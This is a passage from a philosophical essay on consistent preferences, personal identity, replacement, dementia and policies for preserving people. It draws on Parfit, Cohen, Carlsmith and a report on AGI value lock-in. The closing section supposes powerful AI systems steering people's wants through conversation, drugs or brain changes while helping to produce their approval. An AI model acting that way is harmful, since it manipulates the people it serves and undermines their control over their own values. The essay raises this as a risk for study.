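where p is the amount of pleasure, and r is 1 for a life in the real world and 0 for one in the machine. More pleasure always raises the score, but pleasure alone can never contribute as much as 10. A real life with p = 1 scores 13, so no machine could tempt her away from it. A real life with no pleasure scores 8, so she would leave that one for a good enough machine. Her preferences are consistent, and she still cares about both pleasure and reality. The cost is that beyond a certain point she hardly cares about extra pleasure, and a committed hedonist would not accept that.

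Another worry is that a consistent person could no longer be torn between conflicting feelings. Frankfurt saw wholeheartedness as an ideal of psychic health. The philosopher David Velleman responded with the case of Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. Velleman argued that the man became ill because he tried to disown his hatred, not because he had both feelings, and that he would have done better to accept both as his own. Velleman suspects that Frankfurt's ideal attracts people because they too want to be rid of troubling feelings.

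D. Justin Coates went further in *A Wholehearted Defense of Ambivalence* (2017), arguing that wholeheartedness is the defect in many ordinary situations. For instance, a woman whose father dies after a long and painful illness may feel both grief and relief. Both feelings fit what has happened, and if she felt only one, she would be missing something.

This argument strongly supports mixed feelings but only weakly supports inconsistent preferences. The Rat Man could love and hate his father and still consistently prefer visiting him to staying away. He could also endorse both feelings on reflection and still lack peace of mind. Ambivalence threatens consistency only when it produces a preference cycle or reversal.

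Susan Wolf's "Moral Saints" (1982) describes what people might lose if one value took over. Wolf defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. Such a person has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve her backhand, because she could always be helping someone instead. She may also have to avoid cynical or sarcastic humour. Wolf finds this life strangely barren, and argues that people have good reason not to want themselves or their friends to be saints.

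A saint would keep honesty and compassion, the traits that participants in the moral-self studies treated as most central, and lose some of those they treated as marginal. Judged by her moral character, she might seem more herself than ever, even if her old friends missed her sense of humour. But Wolf objects to letting one value dominate, and consistency doesn't require that. Ana could have a settled view of how much of her time should go to famine relief and how much to the oboe. One value is more likely to dominate if she makes her values consistent by looking for a single principle behind them all.

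The novelist R. Scott Bakker worries that people could lose the ability to judge such changes. He uses the term "crash space" for situations in which human ways of understanding one another stop working. We judge other people with mental shortcuts, which are reliable only because most minds work alike. If a friend cries at a funeral, we assume she is sad and try to comfort her. If people could switch grief on and off, we could infer much less from her tears or their absence. Our sense of whether someone is still human would become unreliable for the same reason.

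Bakker's worry applies to redesigned minds more than to reflective ones. If Ana only thinks about her life for a few years, her friends can still read her face. But nobody could find every contradiction in a large mind by ordinary thinking, so if Ana were determined to become fully self-consistent, she would probably have to alter her mind in the ways that worry Bakker. Her friends' horror or approval would then be poor evidence of whether she had kept her humanity.

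### Settled lives and improved minds

Many people with unusually unified lives are plainly human. A nun who has kept the same vows for fifty years, or a farmer who has never wanted to live anywhere else, may have few serious conflicts left. They are probably no more consistent than other people when choosing between lotteries, but they have settled the preferences that matter most to them. So if full consistency did make people less human, the cause would presumably be removing their remaining, less important conflicts, or the method used to remove them.

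Growing up resolves some conflicts between a person's wishes. A small child may want to live on the moon and never to spend a night away from home. By adulthood she has usually dropped at least one of these wishes, and nobody thinks this makes her less human. Adults also acquire new conflicts, such as those between work and family, so growing up doesn't lead steadily towards consistency.

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues more ambitiously that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people there is some way of becoming posthuman that could be good for them. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. The capacities he considers are healthy lifespan, thinking and emotion. He deliberately leaves out costs, risks and effects on society.

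Bostrom describes the change as you would experience it. At first your memory and concentration improve, and you are astonished at how many beliefs you have held without considering the evidence. You watch less television and take up the saxophone. You stop spending your weekends in the pub talking about football, and find new friends. At 170 you are healthier than ever and speak a language that can express thoughts no present human could have. You still listen to music, sympathise with people in trouble and work to reduce the suffering of animals.

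By Bostrom's definition, a posthuman can be recognisably human. Someone who stayed healthy for 300 years but was otherwise ordinary would count as posthuman, and her neighbours would still recognise her as human. Consistency is not one of the three capacities in his definition, but a fully self-consistent mind would probably also count as posthuman because of the reasoning power it would need.

Bostrom's story is persuasive partly because his character keeps her warmth, humour and compassion. She therefore does well on the tests of shared psychology and moral character, although her old friends might disagree. Bostrom also admits that people cannot imagine the more distant possibilities clearly.

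Stoner (2020), in *Stable Strategies for Personal Development*, uses a different story to argue that radical enhancement would probably be a mistake. In Eileen Gunn's "Stable Strategies for Middle Management", an office worker called Margaret wants to be the boss, so she buys a genetic treatment that gives her insect traits. Her tongue becomes a stiletto, and she grows less patient with people. Eventually she bites her boss's head off, which she thinks should help her career. The treatment works as she wanted, but Stoner thinks it was a mistake because her ambitions were bad for her, and being better at pursuing them made her less likely to outgrow them.

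Stoner thinks most people are in Margaret's position. He cites research by Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, who found that people of all ages believed they had changed a lot in the past but expected to change relatively little in future. At sixteen, he says, he would happily have dulled his curiosity about everything except football. He gave up the game before he was eighteen, largely because too many other things interested him, and he is relieved that the treatment wasn't available to him.

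An obvious objection is that Margaret bought a very specialised treatment, while a longer life or a better memory would be useful whatever she came to value. Stoner replies that specialised treatments are likely to come first, and that even eternal youth might keep people attached to childish values. The second reply is weaker, because someone with a thousand years to live also has more time to outgrow her mistakes. Like Bostrom, Stoner relies on a story whose author chose the ending. Their conclusions are compatible, since enhancement could be good for most people in some form and still be a bad bet for someone choosing by her present values.

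Permanently making a person's preferences consistent would carry a risk similar to that of the enhancements Stoner discusses, though Stoner does not consider this case. The risk is much smaller if her preferences are consistent at any given time but she can still revise them as she learns.

### Staying the same for ever

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that nobody could live for ever and remain both interested in life and the same person. In Mitchell-Yellin's account, the argument concerns a character in the opera *The Makropulos Case* who has been 42 for about 300 years. It depends on what Williams called categorical desires, such as the desire to finish a book or bring up a child, which give people a reason to go on living. A desire for a good dinner gives no such reason, because it matters only to someone who is going to be alive anyway.

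If Makropulos's character stays fixed, everything that could mean something to a woman like her will eventually have happened, and she will be bored. She could avoid boredom by acquiring new categorical desires, but then the woman who enjoys the distant future would not be her. A fully consistent person with a settled character might seem especially likely to end up bored.

Mitchell-Yellin doubts both parts of the dilemma. People's personalities change a great deal between youth and old age, yet we usually still consider them the same people. He also argues that Williams should have started from values instead of desires. Once you have the watch you wanted, it no longer makes sense to want it, but it still makes sense to value it, which involves thinking it good, caring how it fares, and wanting to look after it. A person who values her friends or her garden therefore doesn't run out of reasons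 to live just because she already has them. The greater danger is that the things she values will disappear.

The reply has limits. Mitchell-Yellin admits that if a reliable oracle promised that the watch would be safe for ever, its owner might no longer need to stay alive to look after it. He also discusses the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun's objection that something can remain valuable after a person has run out of things to do with it. After 400 years, Ana might still think a quiet life was good but no longer know what to do with her days.

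Even so, the reply shows that a person need not choose between never changing and repeatedly becoming someone else. On one version that Mitchell-Yellin mentions, she can remain the same person if the change from her earlier values to her later ones is intelligible. He cites the moral-self studies to support focusing on values, but notes that moral traits may be only some of the things a person values. The studies are therefore better evidence that Ana should stay honest than that she should stay fond of quiet.

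### A consistent core

Ana could also make her most important values consistent and leave conflicts among the rest. The moral-self studies suggest that these values should include honesty, concern for others and loyalty to the people closest to her. She could still have mixed feelings, conflicting tastes and possible lives she can't rank.

She would do fairly well on all four tests. She would still have ordinary human feelings and a moral character that people could rely on. Her friends would know what to expect of her when it mattered, and she could reach this state gradually. She would also have less to lose than Margaret if some of her present values turned out to be mistaken.

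This compromise can satisfy the second position as long as Ana removes her preference cycles and reversals. She has good reason to remove even minor ones, because they can damage the core. For example, if she sends all her spare money to her sick father, anyone who uses her as a money pump leaves less for him.

Conflicts inside the core are harder to deal with. A mother may be unable to say which of her two children she would save from a fire, and many people would be disturbed if she could answer at once. She doesn't need a ranking to act, because she can save whichever child is nearer without preferring that child. But if Ana has no view about whether honesty or loyalty matters more when a friend asks her to lie, a manipulative friend can get his way by presenting every request as a test of loyalty.

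Ana could also put the wrong values in the core, as Huckleberry Finn would have done if he had included what he had been taught about slaves and left out his affection for Jim. To avoid such mistakes, she has to let feelings outside the core count as evidence against what is in it, even though this will sometimes make her less consistent.

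## What follows for preserving people

To preserve a person, we have to decide what would count as success. Keeping Ana's body alive would not be enough if somebody had replaced her mind, but keeping every opinion she now holds seems too much. The two positions in the dispute suggest different aims. If people can always be steered, preserving them may be hopeless, or it may mean sheltering them from influence or keeping their inner conflicts. If a person can reach consistent preferences that she endorses, preserving her may simply mean preserving those preferences.

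### When people are easy to steer

There is little support for the bleakest conclusion, that preservation is pointless because whoever has the strongest influence over a person will decide who she becomes. The experiments on persuasion don't support the idea that a strong influence can change people in any direction, since most of the change in people's opinions wore off within months. A person can also be worth preserving even if her values can't withstand pressure, as children clearly are.

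Parents choose a small child's language and often her religion, and they influence much of what she will later find shameful or funny. Carlsmith, in an essay on C. S. Lewis, describes a young child as somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent. Parents deciding whether to teach her to share can't consult her settled values, because she may not have any yet, and to some extent they have to create them. Nobody concludes from this that it doesn't matter whether she lives, or that a kidnapper who raised her with quite different values would have done her no wrong. Because she is so easy to shape, it matters more who brings her up.

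People with dementia can be just as easy to steer. A woman with mid-stage Alzheimer's disease may believe the last person she spoke to and sign whatever he hands her. Hirsch (2023) groups such patients with young children as "marginal agents", who don't meet the usual requirements for autonomy. Some of them can still express what is important to them, and Hirsch argues that this ability deserves protection. Most people believe that a swindler does more wrong the more confused his victim is, but he would do less wrong if being easy to steer made people less worth preserving.

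Preserving a person isn't futile, even if their values will change whatever anyone does. Restorers still clean paintings whose colours will eventually fade. If Ana keeps her honesty and her friendships for another forty years, her friends won't think they have lost her because she changed her mind about adventure.

It is more plausible that people who are easy to steer need some shelter, such as a bank delaying a confused customer's large transfer. But complete shelter is impossible, because other people have already shaped everyone's self. Carlsmith thinks adults remain partly malleable too, and that friendship, love, art and argument can all change their basic values. Cutting Ana off from all of these would influence her more drastically than most swindlers could. She needs protection from some influences, so somebody has to decide which ones.

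In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), Lewis distinguished teaching from conditioning by whether teachers answer to the same moral law as their pupils. He imagined a generation of "conditioners" with the power to decide what all later generations would value. Earlier teachers, he thought, were like grown birds teaching young ones to fly, whereas the conditioners would be more like a poultry-keeper, who shapes birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. A Roman father who tells his son that it is noble to die for one's country is passing on what he believes if he is sincere, but spreading propaganda if he says it only because brave sons are useful.

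Carlsmith objects that by this standard, every parent who doubts that there is an objective moral law becomes a tyrant. He asks instead whether the person agreed to the conversation or treatment, understood what it might do to her, and was free to leave. He also thinks offering someone a thought experiment is very different from directly adjusting her brain cells, although both change her brain. It would be wrong to hold people down and rewire them until they believed a morality, even if that morality were true.

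These standards work better for adults than for toddlers, who can't agree to a moral education or walk out of it. Parents can at least avoid methods that would leave the child unable to question them later. The standards also allow exceptions. Carlsmith imagines using a dart that permanently makes its target kind to stop a Nazi who is about to kill five children. He thinks this is permissible, since shooting the man would be, but that it would be wrong to use the dart on a peaceful neighbour whose only oddity is a love of stacking paperclips. The Nazi is a legitimate target because he is about to commit murder, not because his values are unusual.

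The remaining conclusion is that a person's unresolved conflicts are among the things worth keeping. Cohen (2011) offers some support for this in *Rescuing conservatism*, where he defends a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, quote his remarks on a genetic change that would eliminate envy. Cohen would not want to remove all of humanity's bad features, partly because they are "part of the package" that makes people the particular creatures we cherish. One might say that Ana's indecision is likewise part of what makes her the particular person we cherish.

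Pugh and colleagues respond with the case of Charles, whose pathological envy is ruining his marriage. Therapy has failed, so he takes a drug that reduces envy. He gives up one feature of his life to keep another that he values far more. His wife Charlotte can want him to change without wanting a different husband. Similarly, Ana's friends can love her without loving her dithering. Some of her conflicts may be worth keeping because they protect her, as Huckleberry Finn's did, or because she cares about both sides. This gives other people a good reason not to remove them, but it doesn't oblige her to keep them.

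### The replacement objection

If Ana does reach consistent preferences and endorses them, one might say that this structure of preferences is what she really is, and that preserving her means preserving it. Storing it might one day be easy. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it possible to store detailed specifications of values for millions of years. Digital error correction would prevent errors from accumulating, and keeping copies in many places would protect against local accidents.

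If Ana's preferences were all that mattered about her, somebody could record them, kill her painlessly and claim to have lost nothing. A new woman with the same preferences would be even better than the record, since she could act on them. Crude matches for Ana already exist. There are only six ways to rank three lives without ties, so on average more than a billion living people would share each ranking, but sharing Ana's ranking would not make any of them a replacement for her.

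The real structure contains far more than a ranking of three lives, but that makes it much harder to separate from the person. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, people seem to hold their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. A record that showed what Ana would want in unforeseen situations would therefore have to include much of how she thinks. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses one option, whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of someone's brain on a computer. Others could then ask the copy about new choices, but the copy might itself be a person.

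Many of Ana's preferences are also about her own life. She wants to visit her sister and finish her book. A file can't do either, and a new woman with the same kinds of preferences would want to visit her own sister and finish her own book. Killing Ana would therefore frustrate the preferences that the killer claimed to be preserving. This reply doesn't cover preferences that aren't about her own life. If she cared only about ending malaria, a more effective campaigner could satisfy her preferences better than she could.

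### Survival without identity

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a different account of what a replacement would lack. Parfit asked what people have reason to care about when they hope to survive. Suppose surgeons transplant the two halves of Ana's brain into two different bodies, and each half is enough to carry her memories and character. Two women wake up remembering being Ana. They are two people, so they can't both be her, and there is no reason to pick one of them. Parfit concluded that neither is Ana. But if only one transplant had succeeded, Ana would have survived, and he thought it absurd that a second success should make the outcome as bad as death.

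Parfit inferred that what matters in survival is a relation Ana has to both women, rather than being the same person. The relation is made up of links such as memories, intentions carried out later, and lasting beliefs, desires and character traits. He called the direct links connectedness. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so an old woman can be continuous with the child she once was even if she has forgotten almost all of her childhood.

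By this standard, a written record of Ana's preferences does not preserve her, because it has no memories or intentions. A stranger who shares her values has a character like hers, but none of her memories or plans. An exact copy, however, could have every link. Parfit thought the cause of the links made no difference, so in his view being destroyed and copied elsewhere would be about as good as ordinary survival. People who find this unbelievable need some reason to care about the original as well as the pattern.

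Connectedness comes in degrees, so it matters how Ana becomes consistent. Dropping a few minor preferences would leave almost all her links to her earlier self intact, but replacing most of what she wants would break many of them at once, even if she remembered everything and approved of the result. So on Parfit's account, a drastic repair can take away some of what makes survival worth wanting.

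### Keeping what already exists

Cohen's bias towards existing things does give a reason to keep the original. He thinks we should value a valuable thing as the particular thing it is, not just for the amount of value in it. Pugh and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that Michelangelo had carved *David* from a unique material and could now destroy it to make a more beautiful statue of Eve. Cohen would keep *David* unless *Eve* were much better, and even then he would regret the loss. He also recognises personal value, which comes from a thing's relation to someone. For example, a bride may keep her wedding dress even when she could have a finer one. Ana is valuable in both ways, as the particular person she is and as somebody's sister and friend.

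It is hard to explain why existing things should have this advantage, because someone can care about particular things without wanting to keep them. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, recounts Samuel Scheffler's example of Jill, a painter who wants to make particular works rather than maximise the beauty in the world. She might still destroy one painting to make another.

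Cohen's view could mean that a thing gains extra value by existing. Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, shows why this doesn't work well. Suppose *David* is worth 10 plus a bonus of 3 for existing, and the proposed *Eve* would be worth 12. Replacing *David* would lose 13 and gain 12, so we should keep *David*. But if we replaced it anyway, *Eve* would get the bonus too. We would then have lost 13 and gained 15, so we should be glad of a replacement that we ought to have refused.

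A bonus is even less suitable for people. If Ana's were 3, a replacement who was 4 points happier would justify killing her, and a larger bonus would only mean that the replacement had to be happier still. Bader suggests that existing things may have a status that others must respect, rather than more value. Nebel (2022), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, compares several explanations and prefers what he calls object-affecting conservatism. As Quigley describes it, some things, most obviously people, matter for their own sake, and we have a reason to preserve them when this is good for them.

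This is the best answer to the replacement objection. A new woman might be happier than Ana and share all her values, but her happiness would do nothing for Ana. The same is true of an exact copy if the copy is someone else. Anyone who agrees with Parfit will say that Ana loses nothing worth caring about when an exact copy replaces her, so the dispute about copies remains. But the written record and the like-minded stranger are no longer a problem.

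Quigley prefers to explain the bias by attachment. People grow attached to the things that make up their lives, losing those things hurts, and someone who always looks for an improvement will rarely be content. This explains why a man shouldn't keep comparing his wife with possible replacements. It would be too narrow as an account of why people matter, because a hermit nobody is attached to is no more replaceable than anyone else.

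### Moral status without consistency

On the usual accounts of moral status, people don't have to be consistent to have a status that others must respect. Some philosophers base this status on the ability to suffer and enjoy things, and others on the ability to care about something or to think about what to do. Ana can do all of these even though her preferences are circular. Immanuel Kant tied human dignity to reason, but he meant a capacity that people still have when they reason badly.

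A consistency requirement would also have intolerable results. Probably nobody has ever been fully self-consistent, so nobody would qualify. If status came in proportion to consistency, a shopper who scored 0.95 in the Dutch budget experiment would matter more than one who scored 0.80. People may admire the first shopper's more careful choices, but those choices don't give her a stronger claim to be saved.

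### When dementia changes what someone wants

Dementia can force families to choose between a person's present wishes and her earlier values. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) describes Ms Bell, a fictional woman with fairly advanced dementia who lives at home with the help of carers. Lately she has been giving family heirlooms to neighbours and friends, which she greatly enjoys. Keeping these things in the family used to matter a lot to her. When her daughter Claire reminds her of this, she makes a joke and changes the subject.

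Past wishes don't usually count against present ones. If a six-year-old boy decides he would like to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday, but no longer wants to when he turns fifty, he has no reason to do it. Claire's problem is that her mother may have forgotten what she used to think, rather than changed her mind as the boy did.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished people's interest in pleasant experiences from what he called critical interests, which concern whether their lives are going well by standards they could get wrong. He thought a person's present view settles her critical interests as long as she still has a sense of her life as a whole. If she loses that sense, others should follow her earlier view. On this view, if Ms Bell has lost it, Claire should keep the heirlooms in the family.

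Rebecca Dresser, who writes on law and medical ethics, holds that a patient's interests depend on her present abilities. On this view, if Ms Bell can no longer care where the heirlooms go, their destination doesn't affect her welfare, but the pleasure of giving them away does. This is harder to accept for another of Franklin-Hall's cases, Mr Amato, who is fairly content in a care home although he wanders about half-dressed and has little privacy. The staff find it easiest not to worry, since he doesn't seem to mind, but his children remember that he thought privacy essential to living with dignity.

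In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) disputes Dworkin's claim that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests. She argues that to value something, a person needs only to think it good, be able to say something about why, and recognise that they could be wrong. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can do this without any view of their lives as a whole. Franklin-Hall reports that Jaworska later lowered the requirement to the ability to care about something in a steady, emotional way. Ms Bell clearly cares about making other people happy, so her present view should decide.

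Franklin-Hall's own answer depends on whether Ms Bell can still understand what she used to value and why. If she can, and now thinks differently, she has revised her old value and it no longer counts. If she can't, she has never revised it, and it remains her last considered view. Her present concerns count as well. If Ms Bell keeps her old wish for as long as she can understand it, the four answers diverge as her dementia advances.

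| Ms Bell's condition | Dworkin | Dresser | Jaworska | Franklin-Hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 75, she understands her old wish and still holds it | Old wish counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| At 85, she has no view of her life as a whole and can't understand the old wish, but loves giving | Old wish counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts, and so does her love of giving |
| At 88, she no longer steadily cares about anything | Old wish counts | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts |

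On Jaworska's later view, Ms Bell's old wish stops counting when she is 85 and counts again when she is 88. Franklin-Hall finds this strange, especially as Claire could see it coming. Claire would have to accept that keeping the heirlooms did nothing for her mother at 85, while knowing that it would matter again at 88. Dworkin avoids this only by ignoring what Ms Bell cares about at 85. Franklin-Hall's view avoids both problems, but it leaves Claire to weigh the old wish against the new pleasure. She may be able to respect both by putting away the few pieces that meant most to her mother and leaving her plenty of other things to give.

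Compromise is harder when a life is at stake. *Advance Directives* describes Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in a seemingly random order. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she might get after developing dementia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* defines such a document as instructions that people leave for a time when they can't make their own medical decisions. Dworkin thought that ignoring the document would violate Margo's autonomy, even if she was now enjoying her life. Dresser would base the decision on the life she could still enjoy, and Jaworska's approach would also favour treatment if Margo still valued her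 painting.

Franklin-Hall concentrates on smaller decisions because matters of life and death raise further moral questions and tend to force an all-or-nothing choice. One reason to treat Margo is that doctors can stop treatment later but can't reverse a decision to let her die. Some philosophers deny that a patient with severe dementia is still the person who signed the directive, which would make it a stranger's order. A more moderate view is that earlier wishes count for less as the patient's links to her earlier self weaken, which fits Parfit's idea that connectedness comes in degrees. Margo's directive might then have real authority soon after her diagnosis and much less ten years later.

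### Three policies

The arguments leave families, doctors and governments with roughly three ways to preserve people.

| Policy | What it keeps | Who may influence the person | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep people as they are | Their present values, including conflicts and mistakes | Nobody, if the influence might change their basic values | Children couldn't grow up, and adults couldn't correct their mistakes |
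| Allow change under safeguards | The person herself, and her ability to understand and question changes | People she has agreed to hear or who are responsible for her, using open methods | Whoever runs the safeguards can use them to steer her |
| Allow any change they choose | Their freedom to choose | Anyone they let in | Others can steer the choice itself, and some people can't make one |

*AGI and Lock-in* describes how far an institution could take the first policy. For each difficult decision, it could start up an unchanged copy of an AI system or an emulated human mind and ask for its judgement. It could consult many copies and follow the majority, so that random changes in a few of them would not matter. If a line of thought seemed likely to change the institution's values, it could forbid it, and in the extreme case stop all philosophy. The report shows that this might be feasible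 and expresses the hope that few institutions would do it.

The policy would preserve Ana's preference cycle along with everything else, so the trader could go on collecting his fees. The phrase "as they are" is also unclear when someone is already changing. Preserving Ms Bell could mean protecting the woman who treasured the heirlooms or the one who loves giving them away. Cohen accepted some change. He wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to remain what it was, though not exactly as it was. Pugh and colleagues point out that the college has acquired plumbing and electricity over the centuries without losing its character. A glass tower in the main quadrangle would damage that character even if it were built slowly.

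The second policy would let Ana change as the college has. Carlsmith's questions about consent, understanding and method provide some of the safeguards. Franklin-Hall's test can provide another, although he developed it for dementia and sets manipulation aside. If a treatment left Ana unable to understand why she had ever wanted to be useful, she would not have revised that value, and her friends could go on giving it weight. But understanding isn't enough. After taking the pill, Gandhi might remember why he had opposed killing, but he would lack a reason for the change, and Franklin-Hall also holds that people normally need a good reason to give up their long-held values.

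When someone can't use these safeguards herself, another person has to act for her. The US President's Council on Bioethics favoured naming trusted relatives or friends in advance, and warned that no legal document can replace a wise and loving decision made at the time. This gives a relative a good deal of power. Claire stands to inherit the heirlooms, so even her honest judgement about them might be biased, and someone with less to gain should probably check it.

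Safeguards can also fail. Suppose a cult has remade Ana, and she is content. Cohen accepted that his view favours an existing valuable thing over the one it replaced, and thought this was a shortcoming. Quigley argues that people's attachment to what they have lost fades gradually. That seems right for Ana. In the first month, her friends have strong reason to try to win her back. After thirty years, when she has a family and a settled life in the cult, undoing the change by force would destroy another set of attachments, though her friends may still argue with her.

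Most societies already follow something like the third policy for adults, who may convert, emigrate or marry unwisely without permission. It treats Ana as the authority on her own life and gives no guardian power over her. It works less well when other people can control what she wants. Carlsmith's conditions would rule out much of this control, but adding them turns the policy into the second one. Someone else has to decide how much freedom to allow a toddler or Ms Bell, whichever policy applies.

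Powerful AI could make the weakness of unlimited choice much more serious. AI systems might give people whatever they want while also influencing those wants through conversation, new drugs or changes to the brain. Each change in people's wants would then alter what the systems did, which would change people's wants again. A majority could approve of every step, yet their descendants could end up with values that nearly everyone at the start would have rejected. This is Armstrong's chain on the scale of a society, except that the systems also help produce the approval. A possible remedy is to protect a few broad features of human life and leave the rest open, but people would have to agree on those features before the process changed their minds.

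None of the three policies determines what sort of people should exist in future. Carlsmith compares Alice, who would want only paperclips, with Bob, who would love joy and beauty. Altering Alice's brain against her will to make her like Bob would override her values, but creating Bob instead of Alice would override nobody's. Lewis thought that later generations would be less free if an earlier one had chosen their values, but Carlsmith replies that Bob reasons and chooses as freely as he would if chance had produced him.

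Even so, people could badly misuse the power to create others. A dictator might fill the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime, without altering the mind of anyone alive. Carlsmith counts this as a form of tyranny, and thinks humanity should become far wiser before it makes any irreversible choice about the values of later generations. He doesn't think leaving everything to nature is always better, since natural processes aren't directed at human welfare and have produced smallpox and dementia.
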